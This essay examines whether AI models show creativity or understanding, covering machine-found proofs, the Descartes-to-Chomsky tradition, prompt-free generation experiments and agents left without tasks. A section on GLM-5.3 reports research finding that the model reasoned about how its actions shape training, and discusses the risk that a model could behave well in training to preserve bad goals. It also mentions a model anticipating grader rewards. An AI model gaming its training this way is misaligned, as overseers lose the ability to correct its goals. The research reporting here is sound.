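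A defender of Zahavy can answer that the model was given an exact statement to prove and could check whether it had succeeded, whereas Einstein had to decide that something needed explaining. That difference is real, but the reply narrows the claim from "models can't form new hypotheses" to "models haven't formed them where nobody has set a precise problem", which the mathematical results don't test. In February 2026, Hassabis similarly said that scientific taste, which includes asking the right question and framing one's own hypothesis, is probably the hardest thing for machines to mimic, and that they would need to do experiments to develop it.

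### Creative proofs and unreadable ones

The best of these proofs are fairly easy to call creative, because they are new and valuable, and some of them surprised the experts. Aaronson says one result, about building quantum computations out of simpler parts, was the opposite of what most people in the field expected.

Roman Sauer's comment in Proofs and Prompts is the most informative, because his own idea was involved. His favourite trick is to replace a curved space with an object from a quite different branch of mathematics. The trick appeared in what he calls OpenAI's "deeply creative" solutions to two problems, "so different, they could not be farther apart". In Boden's terms, this is combining familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. The model can borrow a trick and still be creative, since Sauer mentions the common saying that mathematicians have only a few tricks and apply them again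 and again. The release contained hundreds of results across 17 areas of mathematics, so this was not a lucky accident like the spilled paint.

Understanding is harder to judge, partly because a checker makes guessing far more effective. Suppose a proof requires 1,000 choices, and a guesser gets each one right one time in ten. If the checker examines only the finished proof, each attempt has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of success. If it rejects each wrong choice immediately, the guesser needs about 10,000 guesses on average. A system that worked this way would produce a correct proof without understanding the subject.

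Lean gives much less help than that. It rejects steps that don't follow but accepts any that do, and in a hard problem nearly all valid steps lead nowhere. Finding a proof within a few hours therefore takes a good sense of which steps are worth trying. On the view that understanding is an ability, this is strong evidence that the model has some, because it dealt with cases that nobody had dealt with before.

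But that ability should also include explaining, and the evidence that models can explain their work is poor. Moshkovitz could not read the Unique Games paper without help from another AI model. The paper cited earlier work without saying why it applied despite results that seemed to rule this out, and many of the citations were irrelevant. Henry Wilton, who looked quickly at several other manuscripts, thought the quality of the writing varied wildly. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

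Many brilliant mathematicians also write badly, and a formal proof is always longer than an informal one because it can't skip anything. But a person who understands a proof can usually rebuild it from a few central points, and Wilkenfeld uses this ability as a test of understanding. Nobody has yet extracted such points from the Riemann proof. Either the argument has no short version, or the system that found it can't pick out what matters. The failure to extract them is evidence against the system's understanding only in the second case.

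Further questions could help decide between these. A model that understood its proof should be able to identify which assumptions it could drop, where the argument would break if one of them were false, and what else the method proves. There is already a little evidence of this kind. Alpöge's files also prove a more general version of the Riemann hypothesis, for a family of related functions, so the method applies to more than one case. And when Moshkovitz asked OpenAI's Astra model for the main properties of one part of the Unique Games proof, it produced them by combining claims from all over the paper. Astra didn't write that proof, but its answer suggests that models can sometimes do the organizing that the manuscripts lack.

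Aaronson expects that once people understand the ideas in these papers, they will use them to do new things, and the same standard can apply to a model. If the model later uses the strange code to settle a question unrelated to colouring puzzles, it will be hard to argue that it had merely found a string of steps that the checker accepted.

Several mathematicians said that coming up with good conjectures was also missing. Nicholas Williams wrote in Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians don't only solve open problems but also work out what the good conjectures should be. The physicist David Deutsch similarly demands that machines choose their own problems. People had chosen the problems that OpenAI's model worked on in October.

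## Whether outputs nobody asked for are better evidence

A question can contain part of its answer, and whoever asks it has already decided what is worth asking. Output that nobody asked for can therefore seem like better evidence of a model's abilities. A child who lists the planets when her aunt asks has shown less than one who asks, unprompted, why nobody ever sees Venus at midnight.

"Unprompted" can mean several things. The model may have had no input text, or only an open-ended input, like the single word "Actually" or the instruction "do what you want". It may also have had an ordinary task and produced something that nothing in its input suggested, such as a discussion of its own future training while repairing a program. People sometimes mean that a system chose its own goal and worked towards it. Any of these can happen without the others. For example, a model with no input may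 write a recipe without having any goal, and an agent with ten pages of instructions may set itself a goal that none of them mentions.

Running a model with no input sounds like the purest case. The model draws its first token from its estimate of how documents begin, and each later token depends only on the ones it has already drawn:

P(text) = P(token₁) × P(token₂ | token₁) × P(token₃ | token₁, token₂) × …

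A base model run this way produces a random sample of the kinds of text it trained on. If 2 per cent of that text was recipes, about 2 per cent of the output should be too. So when the model produces a recipe nobody asked for, that is no reason to think it wanted to share one.

### From Descartes to Chomsky

The idea that speech that nothing forces out of the speaker is the mark of a mind is much older than computers. Carchidi (2026), in *‘Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled’*, traces it to Descartes, who asked in 1637 how to tell a person from a machine that looked exactly like one. He thought a machine might utter words, and even cry out when someone touched it in a certain place, but could never arrange words in enough different ways to reply sensibly to whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest person can. He took this ability as a sign of an immaterial soul because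 he could not see how physical parts pushing on one another could produce it.

Descartes's test, read literally, was a test of replies, and today's chatbots would pass it. In 1668 his follower Géraud de Cordemoy set a harder one. The words had to have no fixed connection to the speaker's condition or to the conversation, yet still give Cordemoy new ideas about whatever he already had in mind.

Noam Chomsky revived the idea in 1959 when he reviewed a book by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who held that stimuli in a speaker's surroundings control what the speaker says. Skinner's examples included someone who looks at a painting and says "Dutch". Chomsky pointed out that the same person could have said that the painting was crooked or clashed with the wallpaper. Skinner would have to attribute each remark to a different property of the painting, which he could identify only after hearing the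 remark. "We identify the stimulus when we hear the response", Chomsky wrote, so the theory can't predict what a speaker will say.

Chomsky concluded that ordinary speech is unlimited in variety, free from the control of stimuli, and yet appropriate to the situation. The combination matters because either of the last two properties is easy to get without the other. Words drawn at random from a dictionary are not controlled by stimuli, but they are hardly ever appropriate. A lift's floor announcements are always appropriate, but the floor determines them.

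### Jefferson's sonnet

In 1949 the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson applied a similar standard to the first electronic computers. He would not accept that a machine equalled a brain until it could write a sonnet or a concerto because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and not by the chance fall of symbols. Turing replied in 1950 that, on the most extreme version of this view, one could be sure that a machine thinks only by being the machine. By the same reasoning, nobody could be sure that other people think.

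Alan Turing suggested an oral examination to test whether someone understood a poem they had written. If a sonnet began by comparing someone to a summer's day, the examiner might ask its author whether "a spring day" would do as well. An author who understood the poem could answer that it would spoil the metre. If the examiner then proposed "a winter's day", which fits the metre, the author could say that nobody wants to be compared to one. Someone who had only memorised the poem would soon run out of answers.

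Turing responded to a demand for self-directed expression with more questions. Questioning is the better test of understanding, because a few unexpected questions about a sonnet are hard to answer from memory. An unprompted sonnet may be a copy, and even an original one doesn't show how much its author understands. But questioning can't show whether a machine would ever have written the sonnet unprompted.

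### Carchidi's argument

Carchidi thinks that Turing's approach has led people to overlook this gap. In a later essay, Carchidi, in *What Language Models Don't Do For Us*, complains that even Millière and Buckner, who open their survey with Descartes's remark, go on to ignore the tradition that grew out of it. His own argument runs roughly as follows:

1. What people say is appropriate to their situation, but no identifiable stimulus fixes it.
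2. An identifiable stimulus, the input, always fixes what a language model puts out.
3. To be creative, in the sense that interested Descartes and Chomsky, is to use language appropriately without any such stimulus fixing it.
4. So language models are not creative in this sense.

Carchidi accepts that models produce new things. He calls the ability to combine old elements into new structures "productivity", and he counts an OpenAI model's disproof of a conjecture about unit distances as an impressive example. He says the model's output would depend on its input in the same way even if the model knew or understood that its disproof was correct. His argument therefore can't show that models lack knowledge or understanding, and he doesn't claim that it does.

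He says a model's output is appropriate because of how developers make models. From GPT-2 to GPT-4 and beyond, they adjusted each generation until its output suited human purposes better. On his account, the output is appropriate in the way a well-designed tool is, and a bad answer is a malfunction.

Carchidi thinks the argument also applies to agents, because even when they work for hours without anyone typing, they serve goals that people gave them. He cites a catalogue of 18 designs for agents and finds that every one works this way, including one that uses several sources of data to anticipate what a user will want. When a companion robot starts to speak because its camera detects movement, the movement is the stimulus. An action that comes after a delay is still a response to its stimulus.

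Someone could also start an agent at a random moment with a random text, or make its choices partly random. Carchidi answers that acting without a stimulus is only half of what he is looking for. The actions would also have to be intentional and appropriate, and people would have to judge them to be so without treating the machine as an extension of themselves.

### Causes nobody has found

People constantly receive input from their eyes, their stomachs and other people. A man who suddenly says "We should ring your mother" may have just seen a car like hers, or remembered that it is Sunday. Carchidi would say that naming the car as the cause is guesswork after the event, which was Chomsky's complaint about Skinner. That is fair, but failing to find a cause doesn't show that there is none, just as being unable to say why a particular leaf turned left in the wind doesn't show that the leaf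 moved freely.

Carchidi anticipates the comparison with leaves and answers that complicated causes might explain why speech is hard to predict, but not why it is appropriate. Language models weaken this answer. Every step in a model's operation has a physical cause, yet what it writes is both hard to predict and usually appropriate. Appropriate speech can therefore come from complicated causes, whether or not human speech does. Carchidi grants that science may one day explain ordinary speech, so his claim about people is only that nobody has yet found stimuli that determine what they say.

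His claim about models is also less secure than it looks. A chatbot needs an input before it produces an output, but the input need not determine the output. The request for a metaphor about time, for example, fixed the subject, but some answers compared time to a river and others to a pickpocket. Anyone who has the weights, the prompt and the random numbers used in sampling can in principle reproduce an answer exactly, which nobody can do with a person. But they do it by running the whole system again, which Skinner could never do.

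The prompt also matters less as the output gets longer. Once a model has written 1,000 tokens after a five-token prompt, 99.5 per cent of the text from which it predicts the next token is its own. An agent can go on like this for days, using its notes from one session as input for the next. Someone had to start it, but human speakers also needed other people to raise them and talk to them for years before they could say anything interesting.

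Carchidi is free to define creativity as he chooses, but his definition is far from the ordinary one. In 1747 Frederick the Great gave Bach a theme and asked him to improvise a fugue on it. Bach did so on the spot and later built the *Musical Offering* around the theme. The request was about as explicit a prompt as a composer can get, yet hardly anyone would think the result less creative than a tune Bach made up unasked. Carchidi could reply that Bach was free to refuse, but that is a point about Bach's freedom, which a listener could not learn about from the music.

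### Sixteen models and almost no prompt

Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, came close to removing the prompt. They wrote 36 openings with no topic, including "Actually,", "Let's break this down." and some made only of punctuation. They generated 16,000 texts with each of 16 open models from four families, or 256,000 in all. Each text began with a randomly chosen opening and could run to 4,096 tokens. They also left out the hidden markers that indicate to a chat model that a user is speaking. With those markers in place, a model given "Let's think step by step." often responds only with a question about what the user would like to think about.

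Without them, the models wrote about subjects ranging from archaeology to fashion, and the most common subjects differed between model families. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming in 27.1 per cent of their texts and mathematics in 24.6 per cent. Meta's Llama models wrote more about literature (9.1 per cent), psychology and philosophy. DeepSeek's models wrote about religion in 4.6 per cent of texts, compared with less than 0.05 per cent for GPT-OSS, and Alibaba's Qwen models often produced multiple-choice exam questions.

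Training explains these preferences better than an interest in the subject does. Kwon and Zou suspect that Qwen's developers trained it on a lot of exam questions. OpenAI has said that the training text for GPT-OSS focused on science, coding and general knowledge. One of the two GPT-OSS models is six times the size of the other, but they covered subjects in nearly the same proportions, with a similarity of 0.94 on a scale from 0 to 1. The wording of the openings also made some difference, so even a prompt of one or two words isn't entirely neutral.

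About 6.8 per cent of the texts got stuck repeating a phrase. Some GPT-OSS texts repeatedly thanked an absent user and wished them a fantastic day. One DeepSeek text repeated a mathematics problem and its solution, laid out as a conversation between a human and a GPT model. DeepSeek's model had either memorised this from its training data or made up a convincing imitation. A few Llama texts repeated links to personal social media accounts, and in at least one case the accounts were real.

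The experiment does remove the questioner's influence. One GPT-OSS text contained work on an algorithm for finding the shortest route through a network, though nobody had hinted at networks or routes. But it also described the problem as a known one, possibly from a programming competition for American schoolchildren, so the text may have been partly recited even without a prompt.

What a model writes unasked is also a poor guide to what it knows. GPT-OSS wrote about law in fewer than 0.2 per cent of its texts, yet Kwon and Zou note that it is not necessarily worse than the other models on legal tests. Anyone who judged its knowledge of law from these texts alone would underestimate it.

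Kwon and Zou released the whole dataset, which protects readers against selective reporting if they look at all of it. Someone who picks out the most remarkable text from 256,000 adds about 18 bits of information (log₂ 256,000), which is more than many prompts provide.

### Eighteen runs with nothing to do

An agent can be more independent than a model that continues a stray phrase, because it can carry out plans. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) gave agents no task. Each agent worked in cycles, and its final note from one cycle became the start of the next. The agents could store memories and message a human operator, who was supposed to reply briefly and only when they wrote first. Szeider ran six models three times each, for ten cycles a run.

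In seven of the 18 runs, including all those with OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3, the agent gave itself a project and worked on it methodically. In four, the agent experimented on itself. A Gemini agent, for example, predicted what it would do first in its next cycle and was wrong. In the other seven, including all three with Claude Opus 4.1, the agent wrote philosophy about its own nature.

One o3 agent chose to study how ants find food. Computer scientists have long searched for short paths using simulated ants that mark good routes with a pheromone, or chemical signal. The agent proposed a negative pheromone to mark bad routes, worked out when the method would be stable, and wrote a program to test it. It could not run the program, so it worked through the steps in writing and found four mistakes.

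This is a respectable piece of work for an agent with no task, but computer scientists had proposed an "anti-pheromone" for such programs by 2002, so the idea may well have been in the model's training data. The four mistakes are better evidence, because they were in a program the agent had only just written. They would have been equally good evidence if Szeider had asked for the program. The lack of a request is relevant only to why the agent chose ants.

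The instructions explain part of what the agents did. They described each agent as an autonomous agent "designed for continuous exploration" that existed in cycles and had to choose what to explore. That description invites questions about what sort of thing exists in cycles. Testing how much it mattered would require rerunning the experiment with instructions that describe the memory and the tools but not what the agent is.

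The operator had some influence too. When an Opus agent tried to apply game theory to their exchange and asked what would count as winning, the operator replied that the game was not infinite "since I'm mortal". The agent then developed a theory that finite things have more meaning. Opus agents sent the operator an average of 7.7 messages a run and Claude Sonnet 4 agents sent 8.3, but o3 agents sent 0.7, so the operator influenced o3's projects much less than the philosophy.

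Szeider also used temperatures between 0 and 0.2, at which a model nearly always picks its most probable token. Three runs from the same instructions can then be similar just because sampling added little randomness. Low temperature can't be the whole explanation, since xAI's Grok 4 ran at zero and did something different each time. But 18 runs are too few to separate a model's lasting tendencies from its most likely response to one set of instructions.

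None of this would have satisfied Jefferson. Several agents described feelings of accomplishment or excitement. But when Szeider had the six models rate each history from 1 to 10 for how much experience it showed, their ratings of the same history could range from 1 to 9. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible explanation of what the agents wrote.

### Moltbook

Agents began posting on a much larger scale in January 2026, when Moltbook opened. It is a social media site modelled on Reddit, except that AI agents are supposed to write the posts. According to Carchidi, they produced more than 120,000 posts within days. Some discussed forming a union, and others founded a religion called Crustafarianism.

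People have to register their agents and direct them to post on particular subjects. A "heartbeat" function then prompts the agents at intervals to take part again. Carchidi concludes that the posts still depend on identifiable inputs, and he seems right about this. A reader who sees only the site can't tell whether an agent came up with a religion or its owner suggested one.

Even without any direction, agents on a site like Reddit could draw on training data that contain years of Reddit threads, including joke religions, and decades of fiction about rebellious robots. Newspapers also reported the strangest posts. If only one post in 10,000 looked remarkable by chance, 120,000 posts would still supply a dozen for an article. Moltbook is interesting for how agents influence one another, but it is much weaker evidence of what a model would do unasked than Szeider's small experiment.

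### The case of GLM-5.3

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes a striking recent example, which the researchers found while reading transcripts of standard behavioural tests for the safety organisation Apollo Research. GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, occasionally reasoned that its actions might become training material and so shape what future models do. For instance, it considered that developers might reinforce a bad action and make similar ones more likely. The tests did not mention training or future models, and the researchers had not tried to elicit such reasoning.

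*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) quotes some of this reasoning. In one transcript the model wrote that "dishonest hacks could poison training data". In another it called resisting shutdown a "pattern that must NOT be reinforced". Højmark and Newman still find this reasoning worrying, because a model with bad goals could use it to behave well in training and so keep those goals.

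GLM-5.3 had tasks and instructions throughout, so only the content of its reasoning was unprompted, but that content is still informative. Suppose a model with a habit of thinking about its own training does so in one transcript in 100, and a model without the habit does so in one in 10,000. A single randomly chosen transcript that contains such a passage then favours the habit by 100 to 1. If the researchers had asked about training, both models would have discussed it nearly every time, and the researchers would have learned almost nothing about the habit.

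Here too, a few examples from a large collection of transcripts prove little unless readers know how large the collection was. On the same figures, a model without the habit has a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one such passage in 10,000 transcripts (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰). It helps that N8 Programs describes something similar in a model from another company. During training, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 recognised that a published answer was wrong but expected the grader to reward that answer, and reasoned that training would penalise it for giving the honest one.

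It is harder to say whether GLM-5.3 understood what it was writing about. It reasoned correctly that reinforcement makes rewarded actions more likely, and it applied this to its own case. But people have written a great deal online about how an AI might protect its goals from training. A model that had learned to imitate this writing might produce the same passages, so the passages alone are hardly better evidence of understanding than of imitation.

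Højmark and Newman's best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about tests and rewards during reinforcement learning. OpenAI has seen such reasoning in one of its own models. By the end of training aimed at capabilities, the reasoning was so elaborate that researchers could not easily tell whether the model thought it was being tested. A model that has learned to look for signs of a test may also find them in an environment that never mentions one, so it may have inferred more from the setting than the wording stated.

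Comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 could help check this explanation. TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026) reports that the two have the same base model and that Z.ai credits GLM-5.3's improvements to post-training. If GLM-5.2 reasons about its training much less often in the same tests, the newer post-training is probably responsible. Researchers could also tell GLM-5.3 in some tests that nobody will train on its output. If its actions then changed in the way its reasoning implies, that reasoning would be more than a learned phrase.

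GPT-OSS hardly ever wrote about law unprompted. Both that result and this case suggest that outputs nobody asked for are good evidence of what a model tends to do, but much weaker evidence of what it can do. Asking a model about a subject is usually a quicker and more reliable way to find out whether it understands it.

### Choosing the problem

Some people think the tendency to produce outputs unprompted is what matters. David Deutsch holds that human thinking consists mainly of choosing motivations, whereas turning a prompt into an output is mechanical. According to The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, OpenAI's Sam Altman asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

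Choosing a problem is easy, however. A program can do it by drawing a title at random from a list of unsolved problems, and the o3 agent did it when it chose ants as its subject. Deutsch's standard is demanding because it also requires a solution and a true account of how the system reached it. An agent's notes and drafts would help to check that account, as a scientist's notebooks do.

The standard is also too high for most people. Many doctoral students work on problems their supervisors chose, and in 1900 David Hilbert listed 23 problems that other mathematicians worked on for decades. Nobody thinks those mathematicians understood their solutions less because Hilbert posed the problems. Meeting Deutsch's standard would be very good evidence of general intelligence, but a system could fall well short of it and still understand a great deal.

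In *The Einstein AI model* (2025), Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, makes a related demand based on his own experience. He was an excellent student who could guess what examiners would ask, and was shocked to find himself a mediocre researcher. He thinks current training produces models with similar talents, which he calls "yes-men on servers". He wants a system that asks questions nobody has thought of or dared to ask, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun.

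Wolf illustrates the difference with the board game Go. In 2016 the program AlphaGo surprised experts with the 37th move of a game against the champion Lee Sedol. Wolf calls the move a straight-A answer to a question already contained in the rules, and says the equivalent of Einstein's work would be inventing Go. He also expected models to produce an exceptionally elegant proof soon, but did not think it would count either.

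Wolf's claim that models had not created new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is out of date, since the proofs of October 2026 did so repeatedly. His main demand, that models ask new questions, is still unmet, because people had posed those problems. That demand is hard to turn into a test, because a new question is easy to generate but it may take years to learn whether it was worth asking. Most people who challenge a consensus are wrong, so a system that challenged every textbook would usually be wrong too.

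Wolf suggests testing a model on a discovery too recent to be in its training data, to see whether it produces the right questions. As with rediscovering relativity, an examiner who points the model to the right subject has done part of the work for it. A fairer test would give the model a whole field and let it choose where to look.

### What a fair test would need

Removing the prompt prevents a questioner from leading the model, but the model keeps every habit it learned in training. Researchers can remove particular habits only by changing the training. For example, they could train a model on text that never discusses how AI systems learn, much as others have trained models only on text from 1913 or earlier. If that model later reasoned, unasked, about how its actions would change it, it could not be repeating what people had written about AI.

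A test of whether an agent can choose a good problem could avoid most of the weaknesses of the experiments so far. Researchers might give 100 copies of an agent a scientific library, a computer and a month to work on a problem of their own choosing, with no operator to talk to. They would use a normal sampling temperature and several versions of the instructions, some of which never mention exploration or AI. Another 100 copies would each get a problem drawn at random from the open questions in the same library. Experts would then judge all 200 results without knowing which copies had chosen their own problems, and the researchers would publish every result.

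If the agents that chose their own problems did no better than the others, the freedom to choose would have added nothing of value, whereas a clearly better result would show some judgement about what is worth working on, which no test with a set problem can reveal. The experts would still need to check whether the winning ideas had already been published. They should also question the agents about those ideas, as Turing proposed questioning a machine about its sonnet, because an agent that has found a good problem by itself should be able to explain what would have made it a bad one.
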